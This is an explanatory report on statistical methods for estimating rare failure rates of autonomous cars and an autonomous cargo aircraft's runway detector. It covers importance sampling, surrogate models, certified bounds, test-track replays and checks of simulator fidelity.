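To do the importance sampling, the program looks at each step for the vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the car under test. For each manoeuvre that vehicle could make, the program multiplies the probability that a human driver would make it by the probability that it would lead to a crash. The program then makes the dangerous manoeuvres more likely and records a correction for the change. The product of these corrections is the weight of the run. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports about 3,500 runs and 936 hours of computing.

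At 0.003 crashes per mile, Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles. Plain simulation would produce 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate with an error of about 10%, in roughly 33,000 miles. That is less than the 40,000 miles that Norden and colleagues simulated, so Autoware was not a demanding test of the sampling method. A car as safe as a human driver would be a harder test of importance sampling, because plain simulation would need about 33 million miles to reach the same precision.

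Such a car may also be harder to test. The program predicts which manoeuvres are dangerous on the assumption that the car under test will react as a human driver would. If the car makes mistakes that people don't make, the proposal distribution may not produce them any more often than ordinary traffic does. The tests also took place in dry weather during the day and dealt with the car's decisions more than its perception, so they would not have revealed openpilot's trouble with rain.

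Autoware made one very unhuman mistake in the tests, stopping unexpectedly and failing to get through certain roundabouts. Liu and colleagues reported this to the developers, who fixed it, so the estimate of 0.003 crashes per mile describes the version before the fix.

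## A runway detector for a cargo aircraft: estimating failure from few tests

Most methods tried on highway driving software relied on a graded score, such as time to collision, which shows how close a run came to failing. Some components give only a yes or a no. A runway detector, for example, either finds the runway in a picture or misses it, and a miss doesn't show how close the detector came to succeeding. Moss and colleagues designed Bayesian safety validation to handle such systems with about a thousand tests.

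They applied it to a prototype runway detector from Xwing, a San Francisco company that was converting the Cessna Caravan, a small cargo plane, to fly without a pilot on board. Xwing funded the study and employed two of the four researchers. The detector is a neural network that takes a colour picture from a forward-facing camera and predicts where the runway's corners are. The aircraft would use the corners to work out its position while landing.

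The pictures came from X-Plane, a flight simulator. The tests varied only the glide slope angle (how steeply the aircraft descends), from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. A test counted as a failure if the network missed the runway.

They also chose the base distribution themselves. The angle follows a normal distribution centred on 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The distance follows half of a normal curve that peaks at the runway, with a standard deviation of one nautical mile, so about two thirds of the probability lies within the last mile. They gave shorter distances more weight because the aircraft needs the detector more as it gets closer.

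### Predicting failures between the tested points

The method depends on a surrogate, a statistical model that approximates the system under test and is fast to run. The surrogate here is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs tend to give similar results. For every untested combination of angle and distance, it predicts the chance of failure and gives a measure of uncertainty.

Suppose the network finds the runway from 1 nautical mile away and misses it from 3 nautical miles, both at 3 degrees. With those two tests, the surrogate predicts success near the first point, failure near the second and even odds halfway between them, where its prediction is also least certain. The correlation between two points is exp(−r/0.9), where r is the gap between them, so it is about 90% at a gap of 0.1 and 33% at a gap of 1.

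In each round, the program picks three new tests, one by each of these rules:

1. **Explore uncertain areas.** The program picks the point with the highest value of uncertainty × p(x)^(1/(at)), where p(x) is the point's probability under the base distribution, t is the number of the round and a is a constant. The exponent shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Early tests therefore favour ordinary approaches, and later ones go wherever the surrogate is least certain.
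2. **Refine the failure boundary.** If f is the predicted chance of failure, f × (1 − f) is largest when f is 0.5, which is where the surrogate places the edge of a failure region. The program picks the point where this quantity, plus a small allowance for uncertainty, is highest. It favours likely points at first, as in the first rule.
3. **Sample likely failures.** The program draws a random point from the area where the surrogate predicts failure, in rough proportion to the base distribution. This imitates the ideal proposal distribution for importance sampling.

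The program runs the real detector on the three new pictures, refits the surrogate and starts the next round. At the end it lays a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two inputs and calculates

estimated failure probability = (sum of p(x) over the grid points where the surrogate predicts failure) / (sum of p(x) over all grid points).

In this last step, the surrogate labels all 250,000 grid points without running the detector, so the estimate is only as accurate as the surrogate's map.

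### Checks on problems with known answers

Moss and colleagues began by trying the method on three mathematical problems, and modelled the first on the shape of the runway detector's failure region. For comparison, they fitted the same surrogate to 999 tests spread evenly or at random over the inputs. Those surrogates labelled about 99% of the space correctly, but their estimates of the failure probability were off by 26% to 58%. With the three rules, the error was 0.7%. As with average accuracy, a high score can mislead because the 1% of the space that the surrogate gets wrong can account for much of the risk.

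The second problem has two separate square failure regions, one less likely than the other. The researchers used it to see what each rule contributes, running five trials of 90 tests each.

| Rules used | Share of tests that failed | Average error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | 4% | 4.4% |
| Refine boundary | 41% | 93.7% |
| Sample failures | 71% | 21.7% |
| Explore and refine boundary | 19% | 18.5% |
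| Refine boundary and sample failures | 44% | 24.8% |
| Explore and sample failures | 32% | 10.1% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

Exploring gave nearly the best estimate, even though it found the fewest failures of any rule. Refining the boundary found ten times as many failures but gave by far the worst estimate. The likeliest failure it found was a tenth as probable as the one that all three rules found together, so most of its tests probably went to tracing the edge of the less likely square. With only five trials, the gap between 4.4% and 3.6% is little evidence of a real difference.

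### The result for the runway detector

Over 333 rounds, the program ran 999 tests, and the detector missed the runway in 571 of them. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058, or about one in 172. The estimate settled close to that value after just over 400 tests.

Moss and colleagues say that random sampling would have produced about 6 failures in 999 tests. But they calculated that figure from their estimated failure probability (0.0058 × 999) and did not run the random tests, so it can't serve as a check on the estimate. By the formula for plain simulation, measuring a probability of this size to within 10% takes about 17,000 random pictures. Even at one picture a second, that check would have taken less than five hours of computing.

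The study shows the likeliest failure as a point on a plot, with a probability density of 0.02. That is about 3% of the density for the most ordinary approach, at 3 degrees and close to the runway, which is about 0.64. Under the assumed distributions, a density of 0.02 means the aircraft was either on the 3-degree path about 2.6 nautical miles out, or closer with its angle off by up to 1.3 degrees. The program also found several separate failure regions.

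The estimate of 0.0058 is the probability that the detector misses the runway in a single picture drawn from the base distribution. A landing involves many pictures, and the estimate doesn't distinguish a brief miss at three miles from one that lasts through the final half mile.

The figure also depends heavily on the assumed distribution of distances. A detector that missed every runway beyond 2.76 nautical miles and none closer would have a failure probability of 0.58% under the researchers' distribution and 32% if all distances were equally likely. Moss and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and recommend learning the distribution from recorded flights.

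Besides missing a runway, the detector could mistake a taxiway for one, or find the right runway but misplace its corners, which would give the aircraft a wrong position. The study counted neither of the last two errors as a failure.

### How the surrogate can overlook a failure region

Suppose the detector also fails in a small region, a tenth of a degree wide and a tenth of a nautical mile long, at about 3 degrees and 0.3 miles from the runway. This region is only 1/2,340 of the test space, so 999 tests placed uniformly at random would miss it about 65% of the time. But it lies where the aircraft nearly always flies, so its probability is about 0.6%, as much as the entire failure estimate.

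The three rules put extra tests around ordinary approaches, so they would have a better chance of hitting this pocket. If they missed it, nothing in the output would reveal the mistake, because the tests around the pocket all passed. The surrogate would therefore predict success inside it too, and every grid point there would count as safe.

The surrogate's uncertainty is a weak safeguard. In a Gaussian process with fixed settings, uncertainty depends on where the tests are, not on their results. A cluster of tests lowers it by the same amount whether the network behaves smoothly or erratically in that area. The correlation formula assumes a degree of smoothness that neural networks don't always have. In the emergency brake study, Inception-v3 missed the car at a single point surrounded by correct answers.

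### Enclosing the failures from outside

Arief and colleagues' upper bound is meant for this problem. It is the probability of a set large enough to contain every failure. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the full construction, called Deep-PrAE.

The method starts with a batch of tests from any search procedure, even an unreliable one. It assumes that more extreme versions of a failing scenario also fail. Milder versions of a safe scenario must then be safe, so one safe test clears a whole block of scenarios. If the detector finds the runway on a 3.5-degree approach from 2 nautical miles away, every approach between 3 and 3.5 degrees from a closer distance also counts as safe. Any scenario that no safe test has cleared counts as a possible failure.

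The edge of the cleared area looks like a staircase, and each step can add another component to the proposal distribution. In a driving problem with 15 inputs, this edge required 5,644 components. Arief and colleagues train a neural network to fit a smoother edge, then shift its threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside the cleared area. This reduced the number of components to 42. An optimisation program finds the most likely point in each part of the enclosed set, and importance sampling around those points estimates the set's total probability.

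In a test with two inputs and a known probability, a simple version of the cross-entropy method underestimated that probability by about 50%, although its reported error was below 5% in most cases. Splitting underestimated it by 30% to 40%. Deep-PrAE's upper bound stayed above the true value, even though it started from the same cross-entropy samples. In a random walk with ten inputs, the bound was at most 2.5 times the true probability.

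The 15-input problem was a car following a human driver who brakes unpredictably. Arief and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 simulation runs, or 400 seconds of computing, would be enough to judge whether the following car's crash rate is below one in 100 million. Plain simulation would need 3.7 months. The true rate is unknown, so nobody can confirm that their upper bound on the crash rate was above it. The simulated car was a short set of equations that received exact positions and speeds, with no camera or learned perception.

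The guarantee also requires the tester to know the formula for the base distribution. The distribution must have light tails, meaning extreme values become rare very quickly, as in a normal distribution.

The runway detector probably doesn't fit the assumption about more extreme scenarios. If extremeness is measured outwards from a 3-degree approach close to the runway, the assumption allows at most two separate failure regions, one for approaches that are too steep and one for those that are too shallow. Moss and colleagues found several. The small pocket near the runway would also lie inside the block cleared by the safe test at 3.5 degrees and 2 miles, so the method would label the pocket safe without testing it. As a result, a bound designed to err high could be too low.

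More inputs make the bound looser. Arief and colleagues derive a limit on how much of the safe region the boundary wrongly encloses. One term in that limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the d-th root of the number of tests, where d is the number of inputs. Halving that term takes about four times as many tests with two inputs and about 33,000 times as many with 15.

In *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, Arief (2025) says the method suits a tester who needs only an upper bound but is not very useful for an accurate estimate. The enclosure may be hard to guarantee, and Arief calls scaling to many inputs a major challenge.

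### Keeping some tests random

A more modest remedy is to keep the surrogate but not rely on it for the final figure. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains how *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* does this. (DNV is a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment.) A Gaussian process again finds the region where failures are likely. The tester then draws some of the final tests from that region and the rest from the base distribution, runs them all on the system itself and weights the results. A poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

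The method also gives an upper bound on the failure probability with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. It doesn't assume that the set of failures has a particular shape, but it does assume that the simulator resembles reality and that the base distribution is right. In DNV's two cases, a cruise control system and a small drone, it gave tighter bounds than plain random sampling.

Still, as with the car that fails both at dusk and in fog, only the random tests can be relied on to reach an overlooked region. If none of 500 random tests lands there, the region's probability could still be as high as 0.6% under the 3/n rule, which equals the runway detector's entire estimated failure probability.

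### What angle and distance leave out

A real picture of a runway depends on far more than angle and distance. Moss and colleagues name the aircraft's roll angle, the time of day, the weather and the choice of airport as inputs that testers could add. Testers could also include low sun, a wet surface that reflects the sky, snow over the paint, markings worn away by tyres, a vehicle on the runway, or an aircraft slightly to one side of the centre line.

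Leaving these out fixes each one at the simulator's setting instead of averaging over it, so the estimate applies only to those settings. Suppose snow covers the markings on 2% of a cargo route's landings, and the detector misses the runway in half of the pictures from those landings. That alone would add one percentage point to the failure probability, an increase nearly twice the published estimate. Testing more angles and distances without snow would not reveal these failures.

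The aircraft was meant to fly in conditions like these. Xwing (2023) said that its system would have sensors that could see continuously in the dark, in all weather and in sun glare. The runway detector used an ordinary colour camera, so other sensors may have been meant to cover some of these conditions. If so, the test needs to include those sensors.

Each added input multiplies the number of tests needed to cover the space. With two inputs, 999 tests amount to about 32 values of each. Covering four inputs as densely takes about a million tests, and six take about a billion. A surrogate can work with fewer because it doesn't need to cover every area equally. But the time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests, so ten times as many tests take about a thousand times as long. Some inputs are also hard to express as numbers. For example, there is no obvious scale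 for the way an airport's paint has worn.

Another option is to treat the remaining conditions as random. Moss and colleagues have a version of their method for systems that don't always give the same result for the same input. It estimates the failure probability from weighted results of actual tests, without the surrogate's grid. On a simple navigation problem, 0.041% of randomly sampled runs failed, compared with about 9% of the tests selected by the method. For the runway detector, each test could fix the angle and distance and vary the light, weather and airport at random. Someone would still have to estimate how often it snows, and the simulator would have to render a snow-covered runway realistically.

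### The certification of the aircraft

In 2023, Moss and colleagues wrote that their method was supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft, alongside the usual procedures of DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. DO-178C requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. This is awkward for a neural network, because no specific part of its code implements runway recognition.

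Xwing announced in April 2023 that it had submitted a certification plan to the FAA, the first step toward approval. It said the project was the first for an uncrewed aircraft to include artificial intelligence, and that the AI would improve safety at and around runways. Axios' *One startup is a big step closer to pilotless commercial cargo flights* (2023) noted that the company had applied in the "standard" category, which covers ordinary passenger and cargo planes and has stricter requirements than the "experimental" category.

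Authorities have taken different approaches to such aircraft. The FAA uses a special class for certain drones, in which applicants demonstrate "durability and reliability", according to its *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*. In 2024, the European aviation safety agency, EASA, issued guidance specifically on machine learning. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a learned component will operate, and to show that the training and test data represent them. A study of two inputs would cover only a small part of what EASA asks for.

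The US government was still developing its policy on autonomy when it published its strategy for new kinds of aircraft. Joby Aviation's *U.S. Government’s Advanced Air Mobility Plan is Pivotal Step Toward Commercial Launch* welcomed the strategy's commitment to developing an aviation autonomy roadmap. By September 2026, the FAA was using data from test flights around the country. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said in Santa Cruz Works' *Joby Aviation Kicks Off Texas Flight Campaign* that the purpose was to integrate the new aircraft safely into the airspace.

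Joby, best known for its electric air taxi, had acquired Xwing's technology in 2024. *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* (Clouse, 2025) reports that the converted Caravan took part in a US Air Force exercise in the Pacific in July 2025. In September 2026 it crossed the United States. *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) gives the distance as 3,199 miles and reports that the aircraft taxied, took off and landed by itself. A safety pilot was on board but, according to Joby, never touched the controls.

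Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) mentions no certificate for the autonomous system, more than three years after Xwing submitted its plan. A pilot on the ground is in command of each flight. It is unclear whether the runway estimate ever influenced an FAA decision.

Joby says the system has completed more than 400 flights and 800 automated hours. Even if 400 flights had all gone perfectly, on unchanged software and without help from a pilot, the probability of failure per flight could still be as high as 0.75% by the 3/n rule.

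## Real cars on test tracks: do simulated failures carry over?

A failure found in simulation matters to a manufacturer only if the real vehicle would fail in a similar way. The most direct check is to rebuild the simulated scenario on a test track and drive a real car through it. Teams in California and Michigan published tests of this kind in 2020 and 2023. The driving software they used is long out of date, but testers still face the same difficulties.

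### Replaying simulated cases with a real car

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues searched in simulation for failures of Apollo 3.5, a version of Baidu's open-source driving software. They then took selected cases to GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The method develops the idea behind the 2017 emergency brake study, and Sanjit Seshia worked on both.

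It relies on two tools, Scenic and VerifAI. Scenic is a programming language for describing scenarios while leaving some details to chance. A Scenic program might place a pedestrian at the kerb 10 to 20 metres ahead of the car and have them step out after a random delay. Each run produces one fully specified scenario. VerifAI simulates these scenarios, scores each result against a requirement written in temporal logic, and can use the scores to choose what to try next. A Scenic program also gives each scenario a probability, so it could serve as a base distribution, but only if someone had estimated those probabilities from real traffic.

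The car had to stay at least 2.5 metres from a pedestrian. The team simulated 1,294 cases, chose seven and ran them 23 times on the track, with a dummy as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Safe | 1 | 14 | 15 |

Of the runs that simulation had marked unsafe, 62.5% were unsafe in reality, and 93.3% of those marked safe were safe. If the simulation had no predictive value, five or more of the six unsafe runs would be among the eight marked unsafe less than 1% of the time. This calculation treats the 23 runs as independent, although several repeated the same case. The percentages are very rough. With only eight runs marked unsafe, the share of simulated failures that carry over could be anywhere from 24% to 91%.

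To understand the mismatches, Fremont and colleagues measured how far the paths on the track differed from the simulated ones and looked for the causes of the failures. Small timing differences alone could change some results. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 0.7 metres in half a second, so if the dummy starts half a second late, a gap of 2.8 metres can shrink to 2.1, making a safe run unsafe.

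The three false alarms only wasted some track time. The one unsafe run that had been safe in simulation is more worrying, because a manufacturer would normally have no reason to test that case on a track. If 1% of all scenarios were unsafe in simulation and the track percentages held everywhere, the real car would be unsafe in about 7.2% of scenarios, and nine in ten of those would have been marked safe in simulation. The true miss rate is presumably far lower, since most driving is uneventful, but we can't tell how much lower from 15 runs of a few hand-picked cases.

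### Training only on the dangerous moments

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues tested a real Lincoln MKZ, running the open-source program Autoware, on two Michigan test tracks. One was a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility, and the other was Mcity, a mock town at the University of Michigan. All the other traffic existed only in a simulator, which tracked the real car's position and moved virtual cars in response. The test was therefore closed-loop rather than a replay of finished scenarios, and collisions did no damage.

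A neural network learned when a virtual driver should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this because crashes are so rare. After each run, the training procedure credits the run's actions with the final result. If a car 100 metres away changes lanes during a run that ends in a crash, the lane change gets some of the credit. Nearly all actions in normal traffic are similarly unrelated to the result, and the credit they get by accident adds noise to the training until there are enough runs for it to average out to zero.

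Feng and colleagues' method, dense reinforcement learning, deletes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins up the rest. It keeps only critical moments, when what the other drivers do next can change the car's chance of crashing. In practice, the researchers identified these with a cautious estimate of the crash risk over a short period, such as the next second. They proved that deleting the other moments leaves the average training signal unchanged. If the noise is similar at every moment, the signal's variance falls in proportion to the share of moments kept.

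The dense method was first tried on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car and earned a reward for every crash. The method discarded 80.5% of the runs entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. The network trained on the remaining 0.7% of time steps learned to cause crashes, while an identical network trained on all of them made no progress.

### Correcting for the extra danger

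A network that only provokes crashes is a falsification tool. To estimate a crash rate, Feng and colleagues trained another network to do importance sampling. The virtual traffic drives normally except at critical moments, when the network sets the probability that one selected vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. The weight of a run is the product, over all its moments, of

probability of the chosen manoeuvre in normal traffic / its probability in the test traffic.

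Suppose a driver would normally cut in with probability 0.001 at a critical moment, and the network raises this to 0.2. If the driver cuts in, the run's weight is multiplied by 0.001/0.2, or 0.005. If not, it is multiplied by 0.999/0.8, or about 1.25. Other moments leave the weight unchanged, so a run with two critical moments, one with a cut-in and one without, has a weight of about 0.006, and a crash in that run counts as 0.006 of a crash. Because only critical moments affect the weights, they vary much less than in the 2018 highway experiment, where the proposal distribution altered more than 400 quantities at once.

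As with any importance sampling, the test traffic must have some chance of producing every scenario that could end in a crash. A network trained only on runs that it controls may stop choosing some dangerous manoeuvre and so miss a failure region. Feng and colleagues found that training this way led to an underestimate of the crash rate. They therefore collected the training data with a fixed rule that chose the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time, whatever the network had learned.

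They checked the weighting in simulation, on a two-lane highway. Plain simulation gave 1.58 crashes per ten million runs of 400 metres. The car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the test traffic, but the two rates agreed after weighting. The plain simulation rate has an error of around 16%, because 234 million runs produced only about 37 crashes. The check is even weaker for individual types of crash.

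### A thousand times faster, or a hundred thousand

Feng and colleagues claim a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* gives a factor of 1,000 in the headline and 99.99% fewer miles, a factor of 10,000, in the first paragraph. The speed-up depends on the setting. This table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

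| Setting | Normal traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

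Only the track tests reached a speed-up of 100,000 times, and they used simpler traffic. In the simulations, the virtual drivers imitated people in large sets of recordings. Feng and colleagues expected that track tests with those drivers would take around 10,000 laps, which is a lot for a university group, so they switched to modified versions of two standard traffic models. For realistic traffic, the evidence supports a speed-up of roughly 1,000 to 2,400 times.

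Nobody drove the 25 million laps in normal traffic. By the usual formula, that number corresponds to a crash rate of about 1.2 per million tests. If each test was one lap of the 4-kilometre loop, the car would crash about once in two million miles, a quarter as often as a human driver by the same study's figures. That rate is hard to believe for a research car, given that tests of Autoware.Universe, a later version of the program, produced an estimate of one crash every 330 miles on simulated city streets.

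The software and the roads differed, but the simplified traffic is probably a large part of the explanation. In *Development of an Integrated Augmented Reality Testing Environment*, Liu (2023) ran a simulated car among standard traffic models, which are designed to avoid collisions, and the car never crashed. The same car crashed 276 times among driver models fitted to recordings.

The 156 tests of a real car on a real track could also miss a failure region. The trained traffic provokes crashes that involve other vehicles' manoeuvres, so any other kind of failure would appear only by chance. Suppose a fault made the car leave the road once in 1,000 laps, whatever the traffic did. The tests would miss it about 86% of the time, although it would be some 800 times as common as all the crashes in the estimate combined.

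### Virtual cars as object data

The Lincoln carried cameras, lidar and radar, but these could not detect virtual cars, which reflect no light, laser pulses or radio waves. The simulator instead broadcast each virtual car's position in a basic safety message, the standard format connected vehicles use to report where they are. Liu explains that the real car fed these messages into its driving software. Liu's report covers the same highway track, car model and program as the 2023 study, and Lynch, in *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time*, lists it as related research.

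The system could also draw virtual cars into the front camera's picture and add rain, snow or fog. That would give a camera network something to detect, but the virtual cars would not appear in the lidar or radar data. Feng and colleagues describe their results as evidence about "behavioural competency", and they varied only the road layout and the other vehicles, so the crash rates most likely come from object data that bypassed the car's perception.

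On that reading, the tests cover what happens once the car has the position of everything around it. They include its planning, steering, brakes and tyres, plus an average communication delay of 33 milliseconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels nearly a metre. They can't show whether the car would have detected a vehicle cutting in. The California experiment was much smaller, but its car had to respond to a physical dummy.

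### Putting sensing errors back in

A perception error model can restore some of what object data leaves out. It takes the true position of an object and randomly marks the object as detected or missed, with probabilities learned from the detector's performance on real recordings. A tester could apply such a model to the virtual cars' messages before they reach the planner.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, argue that a simulator can do without photorealistic images if its simulated detector is as accurate as the real one in each situation. They ran YOLO-V3, an image detector, on KITTI, a public collection of street images, and recorded which of 37,498 labelled objects it found. They then trained a small neural network to predict these results from 14 numbers describing each object's type, position and rotation, and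 how much of it was hidden.

They put this error model into a simulated car driving at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind another. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and the car behind brakes only if its detector reports an obstacle within 10 metres. A gap below 2 metres counts as a crash.

| Method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Detector misses half the time at every distance | 748 of 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
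| Learned proposal distribution | 52 of 100 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The last two rows are weighted estimates of the same probability, but they differ by a factor of about 10²⁹. When the detector missed half the time, nearly all the crashes involved extremely unlikely sequences of misses, so a few runs with large weights determined the estimate. The learned distribution didn't change the detector's miss rate while the cars were far apart and raised it only as the gap closed, so its crashes involved far more likely sequences. Innes and Ramamoorthy had no independent way to check the learned distribution's estimate, because plain simulation would take hundreds of trillions of runs to produce a single crash.

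They acknowledge that their error model has several limitations. It is based on labelled objects, so it can't simulate the detection of an obstacle that isn't there, or the needless braking that would follow. It also leaves out the weather, the time of day and reflections from the road. The 14 numbers explain only part of the detector's behaviour. Given one object that the detector found and one that it missed, the model ranked them correctly about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

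The missing conditions could make the estimate far too low, because they persist from one image to the next. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that is 99% accurate on 20 images a second. If a crash requires a full second of misses, and each miss is independent, the probability of a crash is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If one drive in 1,000 is into low sun, where the detector finds only half of all obstacles, average accuracy falls only to 98.95%. But the chance of missing 20 images in a row in low sun is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The overall probability is then about one in a billion, which is 10³¹ times the first answer. An error model fitted to separate images can't distinguish the two cases unless sunlight is one of its inputs.

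A tester could fix this by measuring how long misses last as well as how often they occur. But streaks of misses long enough to cause a crash are rare, so measuring them takes a great deal of real driving, and the sample-size objection to testing the car now applies to its error model.

### Comparing a simulator with the road

All these methods would benefit from a test of whether a simulator gives the right failure rate. Zhao and colleagues proposed one in 2025, called risk-estimation fidelity. The tester chooses a tolerance and a confidence level, and the simulator passes if, with at least that confidence, its failure rate is within the tolerance of the rate on real roads.

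They illustrate it with invented numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. In 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios it has 45, a rate of 2.25%. The difference is 1.15 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.034 × 0.966 / 500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0088,

or 0.88 points. With a tolerance of 2 points, the confidence comes to only 83%, so the simulator fails a test that requires 95%. Doubling the simulated scenarios to 4,000, with 102 near misses, raises the confidence to 91%, which is still too low. The testers then improve the simulator. It now gives 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, or 2.9%, and just passes.

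The gap between the two measured rates comes from chance in the simulated sample, chance in the road sample and the simulator's bias. Running more simulations reduces only the first. In the last step of the example, the testers run 50,000 scenarios in the approved simulator and get a rate of 2.83%, give or take 0.15 percentage points. That margin covers only chance in the simulated sample. The comparison with the road allowed a difference of 2 points, so a tester who quoted only the 0.15 would greatly overstate how precisely the simulation predicts the road rate.

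The test also treats errors in both directions the same. Zhao and colleagues point out that a simulated failure that never happens on the road may be tolerable, while a real hazard that the simulator misses could be catastrophic. Similar totals can also come from completely different failures. If the 17 near misses on the road all involved cyclists and the simulated ones all involved merging lorries, the simulator could pass without reproducing any of the real near misses.

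### Why common events can't vouch for rare ones

Near misses, which occur in 3.4% of scenarios, are common enough to count, but crashes are too rare. Suppose a car fails once in 10,000 scenarios on the road but only once in a million in a bad simulator. The chance of seeing no failures is about 95% in 500 road scenarios and 99.8% in 2,000 simulated ones. The tester will therefore usually find no failures in either set and conclude that the two agree perfectly, although the simulator's failure rate is 100 times too low. The standard error formula makes this worse, since it gives zero when there are no failures. Zhao and colleagues warn that a small sample of rare failures can lead testers to certify an inaccurate simulator, and that their formula no longer works when failures are rare.

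Testers also can't safely check the simulator on near misses and extrapolate to crashes. Suppose a dangerous event happens when some quantity, such as how hard the driver ahead brakes, is far above average. The quantity is normally distributed, and the simulator gets its average right but makes its standard deviation about 9% too small. For a threshold one simulated standard deviation above the average, the probability of exceeding it is 15.9% in the simulator and 18.2% in reality, a gap many testers would accept. At five simulated standard deviations, the probability is 0.29 per million in the simulator and 2.75 per million in reality, nearly ten times as high.

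A traffic model can match recorded driving closely and still get the accident rate wrong. Liu reports that simulated drivers changed lanes once every 4.86 kilometres, compared with 4.45 for real drivers, and that their speeds and following distances also matched recordings well. But Liu warns that small inaccuracies in each driver's behaviour can accumulate over many time steps and lead to large errors in the accident rate.

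Common and rare failures may also have different causes. Most near misses might come from other drivers braking sharply, which a simulator can reproduce with simple physics. The rare crashes might come from low sun on a wet road, where the result depends on how accurately the simulator renders reflections. Simulating near misses correctly, however many times, would not show that it renders reflections accurately.

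### Right answers for the wrong reasons

If failures are too rare to compare directly, testers can look at how the network reaches its answers. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether a network relies on the same parts of a real image and its synthetic copy. For example, a steering network might choose the same angle for both images, but base it on the lane markings in the real one and on an oddity in the sky in the synthetic one. The two angles would then stop matching if the sky changed.

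Their program gradually alters an image to find the smallest change that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The changed areas form a map of what the output depends on. The program makes one map for the real image and one for the copy, then measures the difference. A second version adds up each map by category, such as road, sky or car, to show where the maps differ.

The real images came from KITTI. Ten image generators made the copies from Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-made replica of some of the same drives. Safaei and colleagues tested one network that steers, one that finds drivable road and one that finds lane lines. For all three, generators whose images looked more realistic or led to more similar outputs did not consistently lead to more similar maps, and any relationship was weak.

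With only ten generators, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so a moderate relationship could easily be missed. A noisy measure would also correlate weakly with everything. Safaei and colleagues partly address the noise problem with a control in which they planted a known difference in mechanism. Their measure detected the difference, while a comparison of outputs did not. But using the measure as feedback to improve the generators brought no advantage.

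The method is presented as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate. It needs matching pairs of real and synthetic images, which are hardest to get for rare scenes. For example, a developer who has no photograph of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle into low sun has no real image to compare with the simulated one.

### Reconstructed streets and generated video

Simulated images have improved a great deal since the track experiments. One current technique, Gaussian splatting, fits a cloud of soft coloured blobs to photographs of a place so that a computer can draw it from new viewpoints.

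*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt a 450-metre residential street in Munich from recordings made by a Volkswagen Passat. The steering network DAVE-2 drove the street three times in each of three settings, at a fixed 20 km/h.

| Setting | Runs completed | Average steering jitter |
|---|---|---|
| Real street | 3 of 3 | 1.167 rad/s |
| Reconstructed images | 3 of 3 | 0.867 rad/s |
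| Ordinary CARLA images | 0 of 3 | not reported |

With CARLA's own images, the car completed at most 23% of the route. It left the road twice and hit a parked car once. A falsification search in CARLA would have found failures that the real car didn't have, and the reconstruction removed them.

The experiment couldn't test for the more dangerous error, a simulation that misses a real failure, because the real car never failed on this street. The reconstruction might be too forgiving, since the steering was about a quarter smoother than in reality. The simulated car also spent 67.3% of its run outside the corridor defined by the real runs, by an average of half a metre when it strayed. Three successful runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. The reconstruction contained parked cars but no moving ones, so it had none of the traffic that the Michigan tests were designed to create.

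Splatting works best near the original camera's path. This is a serious drawback for testers looking for failures, because a simulated car that swerves or leaves its lane needs views of the street from places where no camera has been. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Controllable Surround-View Video World Model for Long-Horizon Autonomous Driving* that large changes of viewpoint make splatted images break up into floating fragments.

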